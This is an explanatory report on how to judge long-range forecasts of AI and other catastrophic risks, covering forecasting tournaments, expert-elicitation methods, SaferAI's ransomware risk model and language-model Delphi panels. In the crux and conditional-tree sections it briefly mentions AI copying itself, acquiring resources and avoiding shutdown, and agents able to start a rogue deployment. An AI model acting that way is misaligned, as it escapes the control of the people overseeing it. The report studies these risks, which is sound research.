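Short-term accuracy has not so far shown whose catastrophe estimates to trust. In the largest test, people who had done well on questions with known answers did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of catastrophic risk than people who had done badly. Researchers have proposed several ways to judge long-range estimates without waiting for the outcome, but these mostly check the reasoning around an estimate and can't show whether the estimate is right.

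Domain experts and superforecasters disagreed widely in the 2022 tournament described earlier. The median domain expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports median estimates for extinction from any cause of 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. For a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 20% and 9%.

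*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* already treats the tournament's forecasts as the gold standard for the risk of biological catastrophes. Doing the same for the risk of extinction caused by AI would require choosing between two figures that differ by a factor of eight.

### What the inference assumes

An obvious way to choose between estimates is to find people whose short-range forecasts are well calibrated, assume that their skill extends to distant events, and adopt their estimates. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* lists this method among the tools for long-range forecasting and calls the assumption probably unavoidable to some extent.

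Short-term accuracy can show whose catastrophe estimates to trust only if the short-term and long-term questions depend on the same things. A forecast of next year's benchmark scores depends mainly on spending and technical progress. The chance of extinction also depends on what goals advanced AI systems develop, whether they could kill everyone and how governments respond. A forecaster could be excellent at predicting spending and technical progress but have no special insight into these other factors.

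Forecasting skill must also hold over much longer periods. The blogger niplav, who compared forecasts over different ranges, knew of no large dataset of resolved forecasts made more than ten years ahead. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) found that forecasters' preference for earlier rewards affects their forecasts, and it predicts a larger effect over longer periods. It used Metaculus forecasts with a median range of 118 days, whereas the tournament's extinction questions covered 78 years. The preference should make people overestimate risks such as pandemics, because a forecaster who predicts a disaster can be proved right at any time, while one who predicts no disaster must wait until the deadline. Extinction creates the opposite incentive, because nobody could be rewarded for predicting it correctly.

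Finally, the forecaster must be able to tell very small probabilities apart, which ordinary accuracy scores hardly measure. In the earlier example, someone gives a 5% chance to events whose true chance is 0.1%. This error adds on average only (0.05 − 0.001)², or 0.0024, to her Brier score, while saying 60% when the true chance is 70% adds 0.01. Exaggerating a rare danger fifty-fold therefore worsens her score about a quarter as much as a ten-point error on an ordinary question.

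### Accuracy and risk estimates in the tournament

The tournament offered a partial test, because the same people answered short-term questions and estimated the risks by 2100. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the correlations between accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

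These results don't show whether the lower or the higher estimates come from better forecasters. They also don't show that both sides are equally right, or that the truth lies halfway between them. If the risk of extinction from AI is about 3%, the superforecasters' median is much too low, however accurately they forecast the price of hydrogen.

The test was also too weak to rule out a moderate relationship. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) simulated forecasting tournaments and found that even 100 questions were too few to reveal differences in forecasters' long-term accuracy, because chance affects scores so much. This tournament had only 38 questions. If luck accounted for three-quarters of the variation in participants' scores, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would appear as only about 0.15 (0.3 × √0.25). With 169 people, chance alone would produce a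 correlation at least that far from zero about one time in 20.

Few of the resolved questions were about AI, and the choice of questions could change which group looks more accurate. The experts did better than the superforecasters on the four AI benchmarks but worse on hydrogen and carbon capture. A defender of either group could decide, after seeing the results, that the favourable questions were the relevant ones.

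More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he does, the experts will have given the outcome nine times as much probability as the superforecasters did, whereas if he doesn't, the superforecasters will have given that outcome only 1.09 times as much as the experts did (0.99 ÷ 0.91). Other questions won't separate the groups at all. For example, both expected about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030.

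### How long one would have to wait

Direct evidence about rare disasters accumulates very slowly. In the 2025 study of biological risk described earlier, the median expert put the yearly chance of a large human-caused epidemic at 1.5% if AI matched the best virologists. If that figure were right and years were independent, the chance of *n* years passing without such an epidemic would be 0.985ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at 199 years. An analyst would need that many event-free years to reject the estimate as too high at the usual 5% level.

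| Claimed yearly risk | Event-free years needed to reject it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1.5% | 199 |
| 0.3% | 998 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Even if the estimate is far too high, this kind of evidence may never appear. If the true risk were 0.3% a year, the chance of going 199 years without an epidemic would be only about 55%.

A single event is much more informative than a year without one. An epidemic next year would be five times as likely under a 1.5% annual risk as under a 0.3% risk, and about 133 years without an epidemic would cancel out that evidence. But this calculation assumes that the risk stays constant, which is implausible for AI, so a decade without a catastrophe from today's systems is weak evidence about the systems of 2050.

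The problem is worse for extinction forecasts, because we can observe only one history and no one would be left to score the forecasts if humanity went extinct. Scott Alexander argued on his blog Astral Codex Ten that survival until 2100 would hardly help us choose between the experts' estimate of 3% and the superforecasters' 0.4%. If humanity survives, someone who considers the two estimates equally credible today should then give the lower one a 50.7% chance of being the better estimate.

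### Two camps argue for eight weeks

If outcomes can't show whose estimates to trust, discussion might at least identify earlier events that would. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an "adversarial collaboration" from April and May 2023, in which people who disagreed worked together to find out why. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were all domain experts. They were suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community, where many people worry about AI.

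Sceptics and concerned participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
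| AI existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The two sides hardly moved towards each other, and the arguments didn't cause all of that movement. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed this to the attention policymakers and the public had given AI risk since GPT-4's release. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

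The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions due to resolve by 2030 whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. In a typical pairing of a sceptic with a concerned participant, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5%.

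The low figure partly reflects arithmetic, not just how informative near-term evidence is. A person with coherent beliefs can't expect new evidence to move her estimate in a particular direction, or she would already have moved it. Suppose a concerned participant at 20% would rise to 30% if the answer to a near-term question were yes and fall to 10% if it were no, while a sceptic would stay near zero. If both answers are equally likely, the expected gap is still about 20 points. In general, if two people with coherent beliefs agree on how likely each answer is, the expected gap between them can't shrink.

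Learning the answer to a forecasting question could still change someone's catastrophe estimate considerably. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a fairly informative question, in which a concerned person starts with an estimate of 25%. Her estimate would fall to 6.2% if an event with a 20% chance occurred, and rise to 29.7% if it didn't.

The participants were predicting how they would respond, and their actual responses may differ. In 2026 METR judged that AI agents inside four companies plausibly had the means to start a small rogue deployment. This finding is similar enough to the one the participants considered that researchers could ask whether it has changed their estimates.

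Much of the disagreement is about what will happen after 2030. The two groups gave almost the same chance of very capable AI by 2100, and fairly similar chances of severe harm over a thousand years. They disagreed about how quickly such AI would lead to that harm. A sceptic who expects AI to replace humans as the dominant force in 2450 and a concerned expert who expects it in 2045 could make identical, accurate forecasts for 2030.

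### Looking for earlier signs

The participants may not have found the best questions. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) searched more systematically in *Conditional Trees*. They interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk, asking each for events that would greatly change their estimate of the risk of AI-caused extinction by 2100. Each event had to have at least a 10% chance of happening, in some cases given that an earlier event had happened. The events form a tree whose branches lead from nearer events to later ones, and each branch ends with a new estimate of the extinction risk.

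The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their estimates of extinction risk. The researchers used these estimates to calculate each question's value of information, which is how much a person should expect the answer to change their belief. A question about a shocking event that almost certainly won't happen therefore has little value.

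The method produced better questions than people usually ask. McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of the resulting questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms, and nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

Despite the ninefold difference, the new questions were still worth little. The best one asked whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffectual. Learning the answer was worth 6.34% as much as learning whether extinction would happen. The second best, worth 3.55%, asked whether AI systems would do something drastic to a country's population by 2030, such as freezing the assets of at least 1% of it for more than a year. The best question from the platforms was worth 0.28%.

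A question tree can make part of an extinction forecast testable, because analysts can score the probabilities people gave to its early questions if those questions resolve. But nobody can score the last step, which is judging how likely extinction is after the final observed event. A forecaster might be perfectly calibrated on whether AI will freeze people's assets and still badly misjudge how likely extinction would be after such an event.

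The choice of early signs may also favour one side's theory. The superforecasters tended to value questions about concrete harm, while the experts also valued questions about whether AI systems were aligned. All the experts were very concerned about AI and the superforecasters were relatively sceptical, so this study can't show whether the difference came from their views on risk, their training or their forecasting skill.

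### Forecasting other forecasters

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes another approach, called "reciprocal scoring". The organisers randomly assign very accurate forecasters to separate teams and score each team on how well it predicts the other's median estimate, rather than the unknown outcome. If one team's median for an engineered pandemic is 2%, the other team scores well by predicting 2%. The teams learn their scores within days, even if the pandemic question has a deadline in 25 years.

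The method depends on each team expecting the other to look for the truth. If both do, a team's best strategy is to work out the right answer and submit it, since careful people on the other side will probably reach it too. But the teams could also do well by colluding or by choosing an obvious round number, so the organisers have to set rules that make these strategies impractical. In the short term, scores from this method correlate highly with ordinary accuracy. Karger and colleagues still call the method a silver standard and recommend trusting it only where it reduces noise or bias, or helps to predict real events.

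The method's main weakness for catastrophic risk is that both teams can make the same error. If both estimate 0.4% and the true risk is 5%, both will get excellent scores. The method also starts by selecting people with good short-term records, so it can't independently confirm that such people judge extinction risk well.

In the 2022 tournament, skill at predicting other people's views, unlike ordinary accuracy, was linked to lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This could mean that more perceptive forecasters see less danger, or that the people who scored well had common views rather than correct ones. People often assume that others think as they do, and those who do so will predict the group well if their own opinions are typical. In their 2025 paper on the tournament, Karger and colleagues found that people who strongly believed in AI risk overestimated other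 participants' forecasts of it.

### Checking whether the numbers fit together

Consistency checks need neither outcomes nor other forecasters. A person's estimate for extinction can't exceed her estimate for a catastrophe that includes extinction, and her estimate of the risk by 2050 can't exceed her estimate by 2100. Conditional estimates allow stricter checks, because their probability-weighted average must equal the overall estimate. The concerned person in the example above passes, because 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% equals her original 25%.

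Such checks can also reveal an assumption that a forecaster hasn't stated. After the tournament, superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of AI-caused extinction was 1% if AGI arrived by 2070, compared with 0.38% overall. Someone who gave both figures would have to put the chance of AGI by 2070 at no more than 38%, because a higher chance would push the risk from that scenario alone above 0.38%. If they expected AGI by 2070, they would have to revise at least one of the figures. A group's medians needn't be consistent in this way, so the check has to use each person's own answers.

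Consistency checks can catch careless answers, because inconsistent estimates can't all be right. But someone who overestimated every risk tenfold might still pass them. The wording of a question can also change people's answers when the probabilities are tiny, and a forecaster's answers could be consistent within each wording but not between wordings.

### Better informed, or selected for concern?

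Without a decisive test, the choice between experts and superforecasters depends partly on why they disagree. Specialists may see dangers that generalists miss. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament who was concerned about AI, wrote that many of his fellow superforecasters suspected recent progress was hype like that of earlier decades. Superforecasters also expected the most expensive AI training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, but a leak in 2023 put the cost of GPT-4 at $63 million. If they underestimated the technology, they may have underestimated its dangers too.

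That can't be the whole explanation, because the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had spent 80 hours on the subject and thought very capable AI was about as likely by 2100 as the concerned group did. But the sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the example of humans, whose arrival drove many large mammals to extinction. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps.

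In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project, one reader suggested that the concerned group may rely on such arguments only because there is no precedent to cite for a break with history. Another said this was probably true, but that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with good predictive records is a strong sign of a bad argument. Both points seem right as general rules, but we can't get a number for this case from either.

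The other possibility is that the experts' concern came first. People who think a danger is serious are more likely to study it, publish on it and volunteer for a tournament about it. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually committed. McCluskey, who saw only a small part of the tournament, didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning.

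Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for biological and nuclear risks. Specialist knowledge of AI should have little effect on the other two estimates, so the pattern is more consistent with a general tendency to expect disaster. However, a person could also have good reasons to think that civilisation is fragile.

Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk that the outcome will embarrass them. They support this with their finding that strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term. However, an unbiased person who expects the danger to arrive in the 2040s would make the same forecasts.

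Selection doesn't make the experts wrong, since some of them may have become concerned because of what they learned. Superforecasters are also a selected group, chosen for their accuracy on short-term questions. Assuming that little will change is often a good strategy on such questions, but that habit would mislead them if AI brought a sudden break with the past. Some other forecasters with public records also disagree with them. In the summer of 2022 the Metaculus crowd gave a 30% chance of a global catastrophe on a question much like the tournament's, where the superforecasters gave 9%. Alexander suspects that the Metaculus estimate was higher because the site attracts people who worry about such risks, so the same doubt about selection applies there.

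A better comparison would recruit specialists at random from a list of machine-learning researchers or virologists and pay them enough that few would refuse or drop out. If their estimates were as high as those of the tournament's experts, selection would be a less likely explanation for the gap between experts and superforecasters. Specialist knowledge would be a less likely explanation if their estimates were close to the superforecasters'.

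## Which ways of questioning experts make their estimates more reliable?

Several ways of questioning experts have made their estimates more reliable in trials, though often only modestly. The best-supported methods are to show experts their own past errors, ask for a range before asking how sure they are of it, and average the answers of people who first answered alone. Those trials used questions about subjects such as football, disease and coral reefs. Researchers who apply these methods to AI risk have mostly measured how much experts agree, and agreement doesn't show whether their estimates are right.

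### Showing experts their own errors

An analyst can ask experts a series of questions from their own field that have known answers, then show them how often they were right at each level of confidence. This can correct overconfidence that they wouldn't notice from individual results. In 1992 George Benson and Dilek Önkal had people forecast college football games over several sessions. Learning only who had won made little difference to their calibration, but people who saw a summary of their calibration improved.

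In a 2000 experiment on art history by Eric Stone and Ryan Opel, people who saw how well they had judged their own answers became less overconfident, but they got no better at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones. People who were instead taught more art history improved at this but became more overconfident. Briefing virologists on AI before asking for their estimates could also make them more overconfident.

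Even brief training can help. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that a course of less than an hour on probability and common biases improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in forecasting tournaments sponsored by US intelligence. A score of 0.20, for example, would fall to 0.18 or 0.19. Training carries over only partly to other kinds of question, so the practice questions should resemble the ones that matter, which is impossible for questions about AI catastrophes.

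### Asking for the range first

The way an analyst asks experts for ranges partly determines how overconfident those ranges are. Usually the analyst sets a confidence level, such as 80% or 90%, and the expert gives a range to match. In a four-step alternative, the expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and her best guess, then says how sure she is that the truth lies between her limits. Judging an existing range may be easier than producing one to fit a given percentage.

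The analyst then converts everyone's answers to the same level of confidence. Suppose a security engineer's best guess is 20 serious break-ins in her industry next year, and she is 60% sure the number will be between 10 and 30. To estimate her 80% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each limit by 80/60, which gives about 7 to 33. This works only if she is right to be 60% sure of her original range.

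Andrew Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tested the four-step format in 2010 on epidemiologists, public health experts and ecologists, who predicted disease rates or the numbers of marine animals. Across three studies, their 80% ranges contained the true value about 68% of the time, which is still overconfident but much better than in most earlier research. In the two studies that compared the formats directly, the four-step version reduced overconfidence by about 0.6 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from almost zero to 1.2. These results are more relevant to AI risk than experiments that ask students trivia questions, because the experts answered questions about their own fields.

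### Breaking a risk into steps

An expert estimating the yearly cost of AI-assisted fraud must consider many things at once, and may give a number that just sounds reasonable. If she separately estimates the number of attempts, the share that succeed and the average loss, each question is easier and some of her errors may cancel out.

In a 1994 study, Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong collected 1,078 estimates from 280 people and found that breaking a question into parts improved accuracy when the quantity was extreme and people were very uncertain about it. Otherwise, it often made the estimates worse. Many quantities in AI risk are extreme and uncertain, which is a reason to break up questions about them. But MacGregor and Armstrong's questions had known answers, and none was about a chain of events that had never happened.

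Long chains also compound errors. If an attack has ten steps and an expert overestimates the probability of each by a tenth, her estimate for the whole attack will be about 2.6 times too high (1.1¹⁰).

A list of steps can also make people forget whatever it leaves out. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of the reasons why a car might not start. When the researchers removed whole branches, people, including professional mechanics, hardly noticed and gave too little probability to "all other problems".

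Murray and colleagues, whose method for estimating AI risk relies on such steps, acknowledge this difficulty. An expert who judges whether state hackers will get into a network can draw on her knowledge of how often they succeed, whatever route they take. If she has to judge a list of particular routes instead, the list will miss some. Experts may also picture different routes, so their combined answers may not describe any attack that could happen. Murray and colleagues therefore stop dividing a step once an expert can estimate it. They usually leave a step whole if there are data on how often attackers succeed at it but not on how they do it.

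### Rounds of estimates

The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, lets experts learn from each other without meeting. The experts answer alone and give their reasons, a facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary, and the experts can then revise their answers. Anonymity makes it harder for people to defer to a famous colleague. The average answer should become more accurate if badly informed people change their answers more than well-informed ones do.

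In 1999, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed trials of Delphi groups. The groups were more accurate than a simple average of people's separate answers in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one, again with two ties. But Rowe and Wright found no consistent advantage over other structured ways of running a group, and many of the trials used students answering general-knowledge questions.

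In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts first investigate the question and answer it alone, usually in the four-step format. They then discuss why their answers differ, share evidence and agree on what the question means. Each expert makes a second estimate privately, and the analyst averages these without requiring the experts to reach a consensus on the estimate.

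In 2018 Victoria Hemming and colleagues reported a trial in which 76 people, in eight groups, used the protocol to predict 14 events on the Great Barrier Reef. The groups' averages were almost always more accurate than individual participants' estimates. Estimates improved further after discussion, partly because it clarified what the questions meant. Since all the groups used the same protocol, the trial can't show how much of this improvement came from the discussion rather than from having a second try.

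Averaging experts' estimates reduces the errors that differ between experts, but not the errors they share. Suppose each estimate contains a shared error of 10 percentage points and a personal error that is typically 20 points. One expert will then typically be off by about 22 points (√(10² + 20²)), the average of nine experts by about 12 (√(10² + 20²/9)), and the average of 272 by just over 10.

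### How wording changes answers

The largest effect of wording on estimates of extinction risk came from a survey of the public that accompanied the 2022 tournament. College graduates who answered in percentages gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up survey, the researchers first showed people examples of very unlikely events and asked for answers as odds, such as "1 in 1,000". The median was then about 1 in 15 million, roughly 750,000 times lower.

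Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement disagreed about what caused the drop. One thought the examples of very unlikely events mattered more than the odds format. Another expected the drop to persist with hardly any examples, because people mostly meet odds in connection with rare events like lottery wins. Percentages could also push answers up, since many people treat 1% as the smallest possible answer. Separating these explanations would require four groups, one for each combination of percentages or odds, with or without the examples.

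Changing the format shifted answers by far more than the eightfold gap between domain experts and superforecasters on AI-caused extinction, though the low answers aren't necessarily more accurate than the high ones. Specialists may be less sensitive to wording than the public, but without testing them with both formats, we can't assume that either gives their real opinion.

Analysts can also misread an answer to a clear question. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel described three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate or rapid progress in AI, and asked its members what percentage of the panel would choose each one in December 2030 as the closest match to reality. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, and the panel's first report presented this expected share of the panel as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

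The share of a panel that an expert expects to choose a scenario can differ from the probability she gives that scenario. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but thinks people will still argue about it in 2030 and that a fifth of the panel will choose "rapid", should answer 20% even though she gives rapid progress no chance. Another expert could give the same answer because she sees a 20% chance that everyone will choose "rapid" and an 80% chance that nobody will. After readers pointed out in November 2025 that the Forecasting Research Institute's report had confused the two, the institute changed it to say that experts expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

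### One AI risk from scenario to estimate

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has combined most of these techniques. The EU's code of practice asks developers of the most advanced AI models to use "state of the art" methods for estimating risk, but Jackson and colleagues note that there is no consensus about which methods those are.

SaferAI's researchers started by listing types of attacker, target and attack, which in one example gave 560 combinations. They removed implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded military systems, and favoured attacks that are already common or that AI could change most. They ended up with nine scenarios. In one, attackers in the middle of a five-level scale of ability use ransomware to lock a victim's data and demand payment.

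They then divide the yearly harm into four factors:

Expected harm = number of attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

Suppose 100 groups each launch 20 attacks a year, 2% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $500,000. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If AI raised each of these four numbers by half, the expected harm would be about five times as much, or $101 million.

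The researchers first estimate each factor without AI from incident reports and historical rates, then ask a specialist to check the figures. To test one specialist, they falsified three of 12 probabilities, along with their explanations, and he objected to all three. This shows that he read critically, but it is weaker evidence that the other nine were right, because a planted error may be easier to spot than a plausible honest mistake.

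Next, cybersecurity experts estimate how AI would change each factor. SaferAI describes the AI's capability with benchmark tasks. For example, an expert sees the hardest coding task that an imaginary model can reliably solve, then estimates the chance that criminals with this model could develop a certain kind of malware. She repeats this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, using the four-step format each time.

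Experts on SaferAI's panels get advice on forecasting and simple calibration exercises. They follow the IDEA protocol, and superforecasters question them about their reasons during the discussion. A security specialist may know a great deal about malware but have little practice in expressing that knowledge as a probability. A forecaster can ask her how often similar attacks have worked, or what would have to be true for her estimate to be twice as high. To find out whether this questioning improves the estimates, SaferAI would have to run some panels without forecasters and compare the results on questions with known answers. Estimating the risk of a single scenario with this process can take a month of part-time work.

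Finally, the researchers turn each answer into a probability distribution and simulate the scenario many times. In each run, they take all the values from one randomly chosen expert. Suppose one expert expects 100 attacks with a 10% success rate, and another expects 1,000 attacks with a 50% success rate. They expect 10 and 500 successful attacks, an average of 255. If the researchers instead chose an expert at random for each value, half of the runs would combine one expert's number of attacks with the other's success rate, which neither expert expects, and the average would fall to 165.

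Murray and colleagues explain that the total is probably too low when a few attacks cause most of the harm, because the experts' ranges describe uncertainty about average damage, not the chance of a single extraordinarily expensive attack. The model also leaves out the likelihood that more criminals would attempt an attack if its chance of success rose.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* reports that the nine experts who completed the ransomware exercise varied widely in how certain they were. They disagreed much more about costs and the numbers of attackers and attacks than about probabilities, partly because a number of attacks, unlike a probability, has no upper limit. Their estimates of AI's effect also varied more as the benchmark tasks got harder, as one would expect when experts have to imagine attackers with tools that nobody has yet used. SaferAI's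 researchers advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

This disagreement is useful because it shows which factors need more research. But even complete agreement among the nine experts would not show that they were right. Murray and colleagues note that two methods could likewise agree and both be wrong. They suggest publishing predictions before trials that measure how much AI helps attackers, and checking other predictions against security firms' records.

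One of their models makes a prediction that such firms should be able to check. It implies that once AI can solve every task in BountyBench, a test of finding, exploiting and fixing software flaws, each ransomware group will launch substantially more "double extortion" attacks, in which criminals also threaten to publish the victim's data. Even if that happens, proving that AI caused it will be hard, because AI systems and criminals' methods both keep changing.

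### What 272 experts agreed on

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method on a much larger scale. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 risks, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. For each risk in their own area, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. In later rounds, the experts saw charts of everyone's answers, along with anonymous comments from the group.

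For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10% if governments and companies took no new precautions. The highest, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, was 21.5%. It fell to 12% with practical, cost-effective precautions.

These averages don't represent a consensus. Saeri and colleagues defined consensus only for questions about who was vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for dealing with it. Consensus required at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and more than 60% to match it exactly. When rating severity, the experts disagreed most about the likelihood of the worst outcomes. The 95% interval around the highest average, from 16.9% to 26.4%, shows roughly how much that average might vary with another sample of similar experts, not where the true risk probably lies.

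The figures also depend on a broad definition of catastrophe. An outcome counted if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. SaferAI's report cites an estimate that cybercrime already costs hundreds of billions of dollars. An expert who expects AI to play a large part in cybercrime could therefore give a high chance of catastrophe without expecting anyone to die. The scale also had no category for a $50 billion loss, which was too large to be "severe" and too small to be "catastrophic".

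Saeri and colleagues say that their numbers describe what experts believe, not how often such events will happen. They add that their participants may be less well calibrated than forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. They describe the averages as within an order of magnitude of estimates from forecasting platforms, but that is a loose check, since an average of 18% would pass it if a platform's estimate were 2%.

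Combining the risks into one overall chance of catastrophe would be a further mistake. If 18 independent catastrophes each had a 10% chance of happening within five years, the chance of at least one would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). Saeri and colleagues warn against reading their results this way, because the experts didn't estimate that overall chance and the catastrophes probably share causes.

SaferAI's study used human experts for only one scenario, but it shows how the estimate was built, so a critic can dispute the success rate without disputing the number of attackers. The larger study covers far more risks, but each average combines many different ideas of how a catastrophe might happen. Its size makes it better evidence of what experts of this kind believe, but does little to reduce any error they share.

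### Panels of language models

A Delphi study can take months and needs specialists who may charge hundreds of dollars an hour. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) replaced the experts and the facilitator with language models. Five copies of a model play different characters, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. They give estimates and reasons, read a summary written by another copy, and revise their answers.

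Lorenz and Fritz first tested the estimates on three cybersecurity benchmarks with published results. They hid one AI system's success rate, gave the panel the results for the others along with descriptions, and asked it to estimate the hidden rate. The table shows the results for panels using GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1.

| Benchmark | Correlation with true results | Average error (points) | Error from guessing the average of the other results (points) |
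|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.95–0.97 | 5.7–6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97–0.98 | 4.5–4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91–0.93 | 4.9–5.6 | 16.7 |

The models clearly used relevant information. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the systems and the benchmark, the correlations for Cybench and CyberGym fell below zero. A panel that always guesses the average of the visible results would produce a negative correlation, because hiding a high score lowers the guess and hiding a low score raises it.

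The BountyBench correlation is less impressive than it looks, because the benchmark has three kinds of task and AI systems find some kinds much easier than others. Guessing the average for each kind gave a correlation of 0.79. Within each kind of task, Lorenz and Fritz found that the panels' correlation was about 0.71.

The models' ranges were much less reliable than their best guesses. The true value fell inside the ranges 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz caution that these were plausible ranges with no fixed level of confidence, so the figures don't measure overconfidence exactly. But an analyst who put the ranges straight into a risk model could badly understate the uncertainty.

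The test also covered only part of what the panels are for. Each panel answered once, so the results don't show whether Delphi rounds make language models more accurate. All the questions were about how well an AI system does on a test, given the scores of similar systems. They therefore covered AI capability, which is only one step in estimating harm. A panel could do very well on these questions and still make poor estimates of how many criminals will use AI or how much damage they will do.

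### Agreement between models and people

For those other links, Lorenz and Fritz compared the panels with human experts by repeating an earlier study in which two groups of cybersecurity experts had estimated how much AI would help criminals develop malware. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from one group's by an average of 5 percentage points. The two human groups differed from each other by 16.6 points, so GPT-5.1 must have differed from the other group by at least 11.6. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth, so agreement with one of them doesn't validate the model.

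Agreement between people and language models isn't independent confirmation, because the models learn partly from what experts have written and can pick up the experts' mistakes.

Disagreement can still reveal a problem with a question. When the model panels repeated SaferAI's ransomware exercise, their estimates of the ransom were far below the human experts'. The briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. Most of the simulated experts multiplied the two to get $165,000 per successful attack, but the question was about the size of the ransom when a victim pays. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded it, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 6% of the human median. Opus 4.1's estimates started close to the human figures but rose to 1.7 times those figures for the most capable AI.

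The rewording fixed a real ambiguity, and human experts could misread a question in the same way. But the researchers found the ambiguity because the models and people disagreed. If both had misread the question, their answers would have matched and the researchers might not have noticed the mistake.

Lorenz and Fritz also used language models to repeat a 2019 study in which specialists estimated how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For 2050 with strong warming, the language models' median was about 65 millimetres and the specialists' was 120. Giving GPT-5.1 more recent observations lowered its estimates by 11% to 28%, moving them further from the specialists'. The new estimates may be better, since the specialists didn't have those observations, but this comparison can't show whether they are.

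Rounds of discussion can make a panel of models look more certain than it should. On the ransomware questions, estimates from characters played by the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points before seeing the summary and 0.5 points afterwards. When different models played the same character, their estimates differed by 4.8 points before and 4.4 afterwards. Anyone using a single model would therefore have missed most of the remaining uncertainty. Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking at disagreement between models and at the first round of answers.

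The choice of model can even change whether simulated experts' estimates are higher or lower than human experts' estimates, though the difference may not be an error. SaferAI's simulated experts often gave lower estimates than the human experts of how much AI would increase the number of attackers and attacks. In Lorenz and Fritz's version, Opus 4.1's estimates of the increase were higher than the humans' for very capable AI.

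### Would matching superforecasters be enough?

Forecasting questions are a stricter test than comparison with human opinion, because they eventually have answers. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters were still more accurate than the best language model, with a Brier score of 0.081 compared with 0.101 (lower is better), but its July 2026 analysis suggested that AI had caught up.

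It is less clear what such a comparison between superforecasters and AI models measures. In the 2025 analysis, the superforecasters had answered their questions in July 2024 and newer models answered later ones, so the institute had to adjust the scores for difficulty. Some questions also came from prediction markets, where a model with access to the current market price can score well by repeating it. This is useful to someone who wants a good forecast, but it is not evidence of independent judgement.

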